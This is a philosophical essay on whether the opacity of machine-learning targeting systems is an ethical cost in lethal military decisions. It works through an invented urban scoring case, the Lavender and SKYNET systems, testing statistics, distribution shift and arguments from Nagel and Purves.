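# Limits on opaque AI in lethal decisions: when opacity is itself an ethical cost

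## What is an opaque AI system, and where does it enter a decision to kill?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence at many points in the lethal decision loop, the sequence of human and machine steps from gathering information to using deadly force. Some of this software runs inside weapons, including autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Other software supports decisions by finding, ranking or recommending targets for a person to approve. Much of the newer software of both kinds is built with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the rules that turn inputs into outputs from large amounts of data, rather than developers writing them. Often nobody, including the developers, can follow the resulting system from input to output. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether that matters in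 itself or only when the system makes mistakes.

An invented case can make the disagreement clearer. An army is fighting an armed group in a city of half a million people. Its software uses phone records, messaging contacts, changes of address and drone footage to score every adult in the city from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a fighter. Each morning analysts give a commander the highest-scoring names, with a photograph, an address and the score for each. One morning she approves a strike on a man who scored 94. That night an aircraft bombs the apartment building where he sleeps, while his neighbours are at home. Neither the commander, the analysts nor the company that built the software can explain why he scored 94 and not 40.

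*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real system called Lavender, a database that the Israel Defense Forces use. According to the paper, Lavender combines calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal action. Unlike with Lavender, nobody can dispute the facts of the invented city, and we can change them, for example by making the software more accurate, to see what moral difference the change makes.

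### Opaque in what way, and to whom?

Opacity is the degree to which the people who use, oversee or build a system cannot know how it gets from inputs to outputs. The usual starting point is an account by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations. As Zednik explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Humphreys considers a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining what it does. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person.

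*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. The commander faces all three. The company guards its design as a trade secret, the army classifies the data, and she has no training in statistics. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, and some months of study would remedy the illiteracy, but she still would not know why the man scored 94, because the opacity of the algorithm itself would remain.

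Suppose it is a neural network, a large web of simple units with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection. Developers choose the layout, the data and the training procedure. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. These steps are well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program them. But no person designed the way the finished weights turn phone records into a score. Engineers can read every weight and learn little, because the weights interact nonlinearly and, as Zednik adds, what the network has learned often does not map neatly onto individual weights.

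Some of it may not map onto human concepts either. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses this problem under Humphreys's later term, "representational opacity". The city's network might combine the hour of a man's calls with his cousin's change of address into a quantity that raises his score but that no analyst has a word for. A complete log of the training would not fully explain the network either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a trained model's predictions from "learning opacity", the difficulty of understanding how training produced that model, and holds that learning opacity remains even with full access to the learning mechanism.

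*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when people could understand it but will not manage to, because it has too many connections to examine or because its developers retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it. A model is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can fully identify, or because it can rewrite its own program while running. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all models that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways.

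That is probably too strong. One of their grounds for opacity in principle is that the mathematics behind a system may not be known yet, which is a weaker claim than that it can never be known. Zednik takes Humphreys to mean practical impossibility, which depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better methods of explanation can reduce it, though perhaps not eliminate it. For a commander, time may matter most, since an engineer who needs six months to trace the 94 can't help with a decision due by noon. A paraphrase of Humphreys on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) includes time in the definition of opacity, under which the person responsible cannot survey the steps of the process in a timely manner.

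In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know but the institution that runs the system could find out. It is "standard" when the expert analysts do not know either, and "deep" when they cannot know, even after their best efforts. Shallow opacity is a familiar complaint against banks, but a weak one in war, since hardly anyone thinks that an army owes an enemy fighter advance notice of its reasoning.

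The people whose ignorance matters are on the army's own side, and they need to know different things. Zednik takes a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues and illustrates it with a bank's loan software: operators, who feed the system and receive its outputs; executors, who make decisions based on those outputs; creators; examiners; and the people whose data the system contains or whose fate it affects. In the city, the analysts are operators and the commander is the executor. An engineer who wants to repair the software needs to know which internal variables drive the score. The commander needs to know whether the facts behind the score are the kind that make a man a lawful target, and a list of internal variables might not tell her.

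### What opacity is not

Opacity is distinct from unpredictability, unreliability and autonomy, and each can occur without the others. A network that labels vehicles in aerial photographs can be opaque even though it is right nearly every time, always gives the same label to the same photograph, and does nothing except label. A program that picks tomorrow's patrol route at random is unpredictable, but anyone can read its code, it does its job, and an officer still gives the order. A written rule that marks every man who changes his phone twice in a month as a fighter is clear and predictable but, in most cities, very unreliable. An anti-radar missile such as the Israeli Harpy, which Wood and colleagues count among the autonomous weapons already in use, selects its own target, but its crew can explain that it looks for the signal of an enemy radar.

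Autonomy here means the latitude a system has in how it achieves its goals. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a survey of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) treat autonomy as a matter of degree and warn against confusing it with intelligence. They add that a system's predictability and understandability also vary with the user's capacity to understand it and the surroundings in which it operates.

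Holland Michel (2020) argues in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that military AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. The vehicle labeller meets only the first requirement. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that this might not be enough, because a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrously wrong ones. Durán and Formanek are more hopeful. Their *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that people can have good grounds to trust a process they cannot survey if it is reliable.

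### The steps of targeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the most recent edition of American joint targeting doctrine open to the public, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. It sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. It also separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know of and schedule, from dynamic targeting, for those that turn up too late for the plan. To see where software enters, it helps to cut the process a little differently:

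1. Collect. Drones, satellites and intercept stations gather footage, calls and messages.
2. Fuse. Software joins these streams into a single picture. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, uses learned models to detect and track objects in imagery and to search text for hostile actors and their intentions.
3. Identify. The scoring model ranks people. Lavender belongs here, and so does Gospel, an Israeli system that does similar work for buildings, bridges and tunnels.
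4. Assess. Staff check that the target is lawful, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon.
5. Approve. The commander accepts or rejects the name.
6. Strike. An aircraft attacks, or a weapon with a learned model of its own does. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues work out to be less than ten hours of film.
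7. Review. Analysts establish what the strike did and, if it went wrong, investigators look for the reason.

In decision support, learned models fuse data and identify targets, and a person then decides whether to strike. With an autonomous weapon, a person approves the attack first, by activating the weapon, and the model identifies the particular target afterwards.

Wood and colleagues think that criticisms of limited autonomous weapons often don't apply to software that recommends targets, and vice versa. They say the weapons mostly raise questions about reliability and predictability, while the software lets people offload the task of deciding who might live or die. American policy calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Bondar and Mande for the Center for Strategic and International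 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones will soon do this and should count as a weapon system. The military is also planning for such systems. Bloomberg reported that an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

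A simpler reason to consider both kinds of system when discussing opacity is that the same learned model can be used in either. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque object-identifier flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the identifier were inside an autonomous weapon that was out of radio range, perhaps nobody could stop the attack.

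Human approval seems to make opacity harmless in the example only because the video gives the operator independent evidence that settles the matter at a glance. The commander in the city has no such evidence. A photograph does not show whether a man is a fighter, so she has to rely mostly on the score. Boothby asks whether a human decision that relies on an unexplainable output is itself tainted. The commander's approval is also only one part of human control, which Spazian and colleagues describe as spread along a chain of political leaders, developers, operators and commanders, with much of it exercised long before an attack.

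### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three demands on whoever ordered the strike in the city. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians who are not directly taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, though there is no agreed way to measure one against the other. Precaution requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

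The score of 94 is the army's evidence that the man is a fighter, so it bears on the principle of distinction. It provides no information about his neighbours, and the risk to their lives falls under proportionality. The principle of precautions covers how thoroughly the commander must check the basis for the score before she relies on it.

### Derivative and non-derivative costs

Suppose that the man was a taxi driver. Fighters rang him often because he drove them around, and the model gave those calls heavy weight. Since nobody could see how the model reached its score, nobody caught the error, and investigators cannot tell how many other drivers are on the list. Opacity here has a derivative cost, meaning that it is bad only because it leads to something else bad. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, argues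 mainly from derivative costs, saying that opacity makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to hold anyone accountable for it.

Suppose instead that the man was a fighter, that the software is right as often as the best human analysts, and that strikes based on it kill no more civilians than strikes based on the analysts' work did. Perhaps something is still wrong with killing him, and risking his neighbours, because of a number that nobody can explain. If so, opacity has a non-derivative ethical cost, meaning one that exists even when outcomes are no worse. An army could acknowledge this cost and still use the software on the ground that it saves lives.

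How we define opacity can settle in advance whether it is itself an ethical cost. Müller traces the worry about opacity to the practice of justifying decisions, since people who ask why a system ruled against them want reasons and won't be satisfied by a causal explanation. He cites Durán and Formanek's version of Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of its justification. Under that definition, anyone who believes that a commander must be able to survey the full justification for a killing already objects to opacity as such. If opacity means only ignorance of how a system gets from inputs to outputs, the commander might find her justification elsewhere, such as in a good test record, and a critic has to show why that would not be enough.

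## If only results matter, what harm does opacity do?

People who judge a targeting system only by its results can still object to opacity, because people are worse at preventing a system's mistakes when they don't know how it works. A transparent model could also have mistaken the taxi driver for a fighter because of his calls, but people would have had several chances to catch the error.

Before the army began using the software, an engineer who saw how heavily it weighed calls from fighters could have realized that drivers, doctors and shopkeepers get such calls too. If engineers can't see this weighting, they can't foresee the conditions in which the software will fail, and the army can't set sensible limits on its use, such as requiring a second source of evidence for anyone whose job involves many callers. Wood and Rebera describe the same difficulty with opaque autonomous weapons.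 Users who don't know what mistakes a weapon might make, or why, may be unable to restrict its deployment to prevent those mistakes.

On the morning of the strike, the commander cannot recognise the wrong output, because a score of 94 based on taxi rides looks the same as one based on orders to attack. Afterwards, investigators may learn that the man drove a taxi, but they can't find the part of the model that needs repair. They have even less to examine if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. Kwik and van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* that several weapons may run the same algorithm, so they may all share a fault that nobody has found.

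Kwik and van Engers also cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators concluded that a main cause was too little effort during design to find the system's weaknesses, which left its operators unaware of them. Patriot was not a neural network, so the case shows only that hidden weaknesses lead to errors, regardless of why they are hidden. A neural network's weaknesses are harder to find, even for designers who look for them.

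### A list of mostly civilians

It can matter a great deal whether reviewers can recognise a wrong output, even when the software is usually right. Suppose it screens 100,000 people in one part of the city, 1,000 of whom are fighters, and that it catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It is right about 98.9% of the people it screens. But because civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1, it flags 990 civilians and 900 fighters, so 52% of the people it flags are civilians.

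Now suppose reviewers can see which features actually produced each score. They notice that half of the false flags rest on one misleading feature, such as calls from fighters who wanted a taxi, and they discard those 495 names. That leaves 900 fighters and 495 civilians on the list, which raises the fighters' share from 48% to 65%. If the software had been opaque, the 495 discarded names would have stayed on the list.

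This assumes that no real fighter's flag depends on the same feature. If the reviewers also remove 90 fighters, the fighters' share still rises to 62%, but the army loses track of 90 people it was looking for. Even if they remove no fighters, more than a third of the people left on the list are civilians, so the army could use it to decide whom to investigate but not whom to bomb.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls the share of false flags that reviewers catch their detection rate. He distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that only tend to go with membership, such as changing phones every few months. A system that combines many weak proxies can do better than any one of them, but Wolf thinks a reviewer is unlikely to be able to retrace the combination.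 If he is right, a detection rate of one half is optimistic for software like the city's, which uses only proxies.

American intelligence faced the same arithmetic on a larger scale. *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides that the National Security Agency (NSA) prepared in 2012, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. One version of the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of phones and missed half of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that this could mislabel about 99,000 people. With more training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which still comes to 4,400 people. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the agency thought the one with the highest score probably belonged to an Al Jazeera bureau chief. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, but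 his frequent reporting trips to conflict areas could also explain the score.

The slides do not show that the agency treated everyone above the threshold as a courier. Its analysts looked at the 500 highest scores, 21 of which belonged to phones it was already monitoring. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of the Guardian disputed the critical press accounts of the programme. The small test sample is harder to defend, since the agency had only seven known couriers on which to base its estimate that the classifier missed half of them.

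### How much a clean test record proves

An army that can't look inside a system can still test it, which is the obvious remedy for anyone who cares only about results. Testing works up to a point, but ruling out rare errors takes a very large number of tests.

Suppose a system has the same chance p of making an error on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who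 has lost no patients in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

To show that a system errs less than once in 10,000 trials, an army therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. If the city's software assessed 300 known civilians and flagged none of them, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 1%, the rate that produced a list of mostly civilians. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would put about ten of the 99,000 civilians on the list.

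Each trial also needs someone who knows the right answer. This is easy for vehicles, since a tester can park a truck in a field and photograph it. Finding out whether a man secretly belongs to an armed group takes an investigation, and sometimes the investigators never find out. If an army could settle 50 such cases a day, it would need 600 days to settle 30,000. By then the developers might have retrained the model, and strictly speaking the count would have to start again.

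The trials also have to be independent, and thousands of images may contain far fewer independent trials. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested vision models on 3,316 video frames, but these came from 80 videos recorded at two sites. A network that recognises a tank in one frame will probably recognise it in the next, so the second success adds little evidence.

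The 3/n bound applies equally to a transparent system with a clean record. But understanding how a system works gives people a second source of evidence, which they can use to predict what it will do in cases they have not tried. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mentions weapons that detect and attack only radars and cannot recognise civilians nearby. A crew that knows how such a weapon works can predict without trials that it will strike a radar even if a family is sheltering beside it. Salmanowitz accepts that explanations would not make a weapon better at telling civilians from fighters, but thinks they would show testers the limits of that ability. With an opaque network, testers have to find those limits by trial, and they may not know which trials to run.

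### When the battlefield differs from the test

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the army will use the system. Recent research on target recognition shows that a lot can go wrong when they don't.

Radar can image the ground at night and through cloud, and researchers have long trained networks to recognise vehicles in these images. The standard benchmark, MSTAR, contains ten types of military vehicle, and networks now identify about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these images still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The backgrounds were correlated with the vehicle types in the data, so the network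 could score well by learning the backgrounds.

Shaya then used a newer benchmark of 40 civilian vehicle types, described in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), with separate tests for familiar and changed conditions. A network trained on two simple kinds of terrain identified 96.8% of new images from that terrain, but only 22.8% of images from a factory area, a city and woodland. When Shaya showed the network only the vehicles, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the backgrounds had been misleading it. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, and on the standard tests it relied on the background even more.

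Changing the viewing angle had a similar effect. Networks identified 83–89% of vehicles correctly at the angle on which they had trained. This fell to 57% on average when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and to 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also ran a test in which the training images showed 30 of the vehicle types at the test angle and the other ten only at other angles. With a 45-degree gap, the network identified only 9% of the images of those ten types and assigned almost 90% of them to one of the 30 types it had trained on at the test angle. For a commander this is the most worrying of Shaya's results, because the network named the wrong vehicle without any sign that its answer was unreliable.

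Studies using ordinary cameras support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model on vehicles cropped from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81% and 88% correctly in two of the videos but only 45% in the other, a difference they attributed to video quality. Liezenga and colleagues, from a Dutch research institute and several European research and defence organisations, tested eight families of publicly available detection models on military footage that none of them could have seen before. The best approached 30% on average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground. These were civilian models with little or no military training data, so we can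 infer little from their scores about the accuracy of weapons in service, but the results do show that success on civilian images is poor evidence of success in war.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that more varied training does not fully solve the problem. Suppose developers train a weapon on images from every climate but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve the test results, they fit it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that opacity makes such failures harder to detect, since auditors can't reliably establish what the model bases its outputs on.

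In war, moreover, fighters try to change the conditions. They use smoke and camouflage, and Wolf notes that members of armed groups who live among civilians may deliberately avoid signs that would reliably identify them. In the city, fighters who suspect that the army tracks their phones might pass them on to cousins and neighbours. The software would then give the cousins high scores, and a clean record from the previous year would reflect how fighters used to behave. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, raises the related possibility that if fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a system might start to treat all of them as targets.

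A system may be safe when conditions change even if it isn't fully transparent. By changing the images and retraining the networks, Shaya discovered that they relied on backgrounds. He didn't have to interpret any weights, and he says the necessary checks require two extra training runs per setting. He also proposes a limit that armies could impose on a completely opaque system. They always know the angle from which a radar took an image, so they can send the image to an analyst whenever that angle is too far from the nearest one in the training data.

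But checks like these require someone to suspect the problem first. Researchers had known for two decades that the backgrounds in MSTAR revealed the answers, so Shaya knew what to remove. Perhaps nobody in the city has thought of taxi rides. The radar also records an angle as a single number, but no instrument measures how far a neighbourhood's habits have moved from those in the training data.

### Can using an opaque weapon break the law?

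Kwik and van Engers argue that an army might breach the law of war by using a fully opaque system, even though no rule prohibits opaque AI as such. They base this on duties that soldiers and states can fulfil only if they can foresee what a weapon will do, or work out afterwards what it did.

Some of these duties apply before a state adopts a weapon. The law forbids weapons that soldiers cannot direct at military targets, so the state needs good evidence that the weapon can tell targets from civilians. It is hard to guarantee that an opaque system that performs well in tests will also perform well in the field. Others apply before each attack. A commander can hardly judge proportionality or take precautions honestly if she has no idea how a crowd, a change in the terrain or an enemy countermeasure will affect the weapon.

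After a violation, the state must look for the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if it can't. It must also prosecute those responsible for the gravest breaches. Criminal courts generally convict people for results they intended or foresaw. Someone who used an opaque weapon can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Kwik and van Engers warn that opacity might shield users and designers from responsibility in this way.

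In the introduction they conclude that AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations, but at the end they write only that "an argument could be made" for this, so it isn't entirely clear how strong their conclusion is. Given the duties they describe, the cautious version seems right to me, because those duties require knowing how a weapon will behave, and testing can supply some of that knowledge. The law also doesn't require perfect accuracy. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will act in the situation she faces, but they don't expect her to trace an algorithm in the field. They suggest that knowing how the weapon's inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough. Their argument is strongest against a weapon whose users lack even this knowledge, and on the duty to find the cause of a violation, where a good test record helps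 little.

Kwik and van Engers discuss physical weapons and set aside software that only supports decisions. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, extends a similar argument to such software in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He thinks a commander will struggle to verify a target if she doesn't know what information led the system to recommend it, or how the system weighed that information. The commander in the city has this problem because she has little besides the score. It is less of a problem if she can check independently, for example by having a drone watch the man for a week.

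### When the opaque system is the better choice

If opacity matters only because it leads to errors, an opaque system that makes fewer errors is better. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should flag more civilians by mistake than other methods do. Suppose an army can choose between a transparent scoring rule that wrongly flags 2% of civilians and an opaque network that wrongly flags 0.3%, and both catch 90% of the fighters. Reviewers of the transparent rule can see its reasons, so they discard half of its false flags, but 990 civilians remain on the list. Reviewers of the opaque network discard nothing, and 297 civilians remain on its list. Choosing the transparent rule would therefore put 693 more civilians at risk.

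The same reasoning limits how much transparency is worth. In the original example, seeing the misleading feature did as much good as halving the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.5%. An opaque system with a rate of 0.4% would have done better. Kwik and van Engers themselves accept a version of this point in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), where they argue that the law sets minimums for performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance should take priority.

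However, an army can't assume the opaque system will be more accurate. Sullivan describes the tradeoff between performance and explainability as a belief among AI researchers, and says a black-box model may or may not outperform a more explainable one. So the army has to measure the accuracy of both systems, and the case for the opaque one depends on how good those measurements are.

Those measurements are trustworthy when the setting is stable, test data with known answers is plentiful, and errors do little harm. Stability keeps old trials relevant. Plenty of data brings the 3/n bound down to a useful level, and if errors do little harm, it matters less that the tests missed some rare failure. Software that picks out vehicles in footage from a fixed camera on a familiar road, so that analysts know which clips to watch first, could meet all three conditions. An analyst can correct a false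 alarm in a minute. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, holds that people can still explain their decisions when an opaque system supports them, provided it has the right role, and sorting footage seems to be such a role. A missed vehicle might be an ambush, though, so someone should still check what the software leaves out.

Kwik and van Engers observe that armies generally use autonomous systems only in controlled environments. Their example is Guardium, an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle that operates autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which is well mapped and changes relatively little. But they also argue that armies want AI most for complex, crowded and changing places, where test results are least reliable.

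The city is one of them. Its fighters adapt, the army rarely learns for certain who was a fighter, and each mistake can kill a family. The opaque network's rate of 0.3% might be real, but the army would struggle to establish it and struggle even more to know when it had stopped being true. A transparent rule would also go out of date once fighters began to give away their phones, but the analysts could see that the rule depended on who was holding the phone, and stop using it when they learned that the phones had changed hands.

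## Would opacity still be a moral cost if the system were as accurate as a person?

To find out whether opacity matters morally apart from the errors it causes, we can compare two systems that make exactly the same errors. Suppose the army in the city must choose between them. Each produces a list of 909 people, 900 fighters and nine civilians, and a team of the army's best analysts would make just as many mistakes. The open system shows the evidence behind each person's score, such as three messages in which a man arranged an ambush, while the opaque system shows only the score.

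The comparison works only if it excludes derivative costs, which are easy to reintroduce by accident. Reviewers who can see a system's reasons can strike wrong names off the list, so we assume that the nine civilians are those who remain after reviewers have done everything they can with either system. We also assume that the army knows both error rates for certain, although a real army could not, and that both systems get worse at the same pace when fighters change their habits. Finally, we assume that both lists contain the same 909 people, so the army's choice of system doesn't affect who lives or dies.

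Anything the army still loses by choosing the opaque system is a non-derivative cost. Many people feel that it loses something. That feeling is weak evidence by itself, because in ordinary life people who can't explain a decision have often made a bad one, so we may keep suspecting the opaque system of extra errors even after stipulating that it makes none. We therefore need arguments, and philosophers have offered several about acting for the right reasons, what we owe to the people we kill, and who answers for their deaths. Most were written about autonomous weapons, and some count just as heavily against the open system.

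### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons even if they decide as well as soldiers do. They imagine a racist who enlists when his country is fighting a just war of self-defence. He obeys the rules of war and kills only enemy soldiers, but he does it because he hates their ethnic group. Something still seems wrong with his killings, and we would object to an army that recruited such men on purpose. They also imagine a sociopath, who hates nobody but does not treat the fact that someone will die as a reason not to shoot. They think a machine is like the sociopath, because treating a fact as a reason requires an attitude such as a belief, and machines have no such attitudes.

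In outline, their argument runs:

1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to leave the choice of whom to kill to something that cannot act for the reasons that justify killing.
2. Machines cannot act for reasons.
3. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses the right people.

The phrase "other things being equal" matters because Purves and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons might be permissible if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They claim that the objection remains even when something outweighs it, so the cost they describe is non-derivative.

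Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that, as far as reasons go, an army should prefer weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also thinks it is unsound to argue against these weapons on the ground that they cannot act for the right reasons. The 2022 paper assumes that it is worse to kill for a bad reason than for no reason. That is plausible when we think of a racist soldier, but less so when we think of a sociopath, whom most of us would not want in the army either.

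Another difficulty is that artillery shells have no reasons either, but nobody objects to them on that ground, because the gunner has reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a soldier whether a machine or a human kills him. Purves and colleagues answered in 2015 that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its victim. They accepted the odd consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary mine, which explodes under anyone without choosing. They added that the smarter mine would still be better at sparing civilians. Their position is consistent, but the example suggests that the lack of reasons doesn't matter very much, since hardly anyone would keep the ordinary mine just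 to avoid a weapon that chooses without reasons.

The argument gives the army no reason to prefer the open system, because a machine that displays its evidence has no more beliefs than one that displays a number. Purves and colleagues suppose that the people who made their imagined weapons might not understand the weapons' decisions, but they don't use this in their argument.

Opacity becomes relevant when a person makes the decision, because a person can act for reasons and opacity can hide those reasons from her. The justification for killing the man in the city would be something he does, such as planning ambushes. The commander can act on that fact if the system is open, but if it is opaque she can act only on the belief that he is very probably a fighter.

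The commander might reply that this is reason enough. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic after a positive test acts for the right reason, that the patient has an infection, even if she doesn't know how the test works. Likewise, the commander orders the strike because the man is a fighter, and the score is only her evidence for that.

This is a good reply, but "fighter" is a vaguer category than "infection". An armed group includes people who make bombs, carry messages or keep watch, and the score does not show which of these the man does. The commander knows that he is almost certainly a lawful target without knowing what makes him one. She is nothing like the racist, and her reason is a right one, just less specific than the reason the open system would have given her.

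### A justification for the person who dies

The specifics matter more if the army owes them to the man himself. In *War and Massacre* (1972), written with the bombing of Vietnamese villages in mind, Nagel asked how anyone could kill an enemy and still treat him as a person. He answered that something about the enemy must make the hostile treatment appropriate. You may shoot a man who is throwing grenades at you, because you are responding to the threat he poses, but you may not shoot his wife and children to distract him, even if that would work just as well.

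Nagel tentatively linked this to whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim, not just to the world at large. A soldier with a bayonet can tell his enemy that one of them has to die, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to burn them to give their government an incentive to surrender. Nagel wrote that violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation" when attackers don't direct it at something about the victim that would justify it.

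He was writing about massacre and torture, but we can adapt his idea to the opaque system:

1. People who deliberately kill someone must have a justification that they could offer to him, based on something about him.
2. An army that relies on an opaque score does not know what it was about the man that led to his selection.
3. So the army has no such justification, even if he is a lawful target.

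Unlike the argument from right reasons, this one distinguishes between the two systems. With the open system, the commander could tell the man that he had arranged three ambushes, but with the opaque one she could say only that he resembled known fighters in some way that nobody can describe.

The second premise is open to question, because the army does know that the man scored 94 on a test that is right about 99% of the time. In an example of Nagel's, an army bombs a village of a hundred people because it believes that twenty of them are guerrillas. Suppose instead that 99 of them are guerrillas, and that a soldier shoots one villager at random. The soldier is as likely to be right as the software is, but the only reason he could give his victim is that the victim was in the village. The score is a better reason, because it would have been lower if the man had behaved differently. The army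 can therefore truthfully tell him that his own conduct led to his death, but not which conduct. That is part of a justification, and the open system could supply the rest by identifying the conduct.

It would do so only if it showed the right kind of evidence. Suppose the open system shows that the man scored 94 because he moved house three times and often rang his cousin late at night. The commander then has an explanation, but hardly one she could offer him. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) distinguishes causal explanations of an act from normative ones, which give the reasons in its favour. Moving house can help cause a high score, but it isn't a reason to kill anyone. On Nagel's view, then, a transparent system that relies entirely on such proxies is little better than an opaque one.

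#### The neighbours

The army does not aim at the other residents of the man's building, so Nagel's principle about deliberate hostility does not apply to them directly. But they are harmless, and if anyone is owed a justification, they are. The only justification available is that stopping this man was important enough to endanger them, and that depends on what he does. Stopping a bomb-maker might justify a risk that stopping a lookout would not.

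The opaque score gives the probability that the man is a fighter, but not how much the army would gain by killing him. The commander therefore has to weigh his neighbours' lives against an advantage she can't describe. If she misjudges it, more people may die for a smaller advantage, which is a derivative cost. Developers could remove that cost by adding an equally reliable score for each fighter's importance, but she still could not tell the neighbours what they were being asked to risk their lives for. The cost to the neighbours seems more serious than the cost to the man, because a fighter knows roughly why an army might want to kill him, while his neighbours may not know that he is a fighter.

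#### Dignity and the right to an explanation

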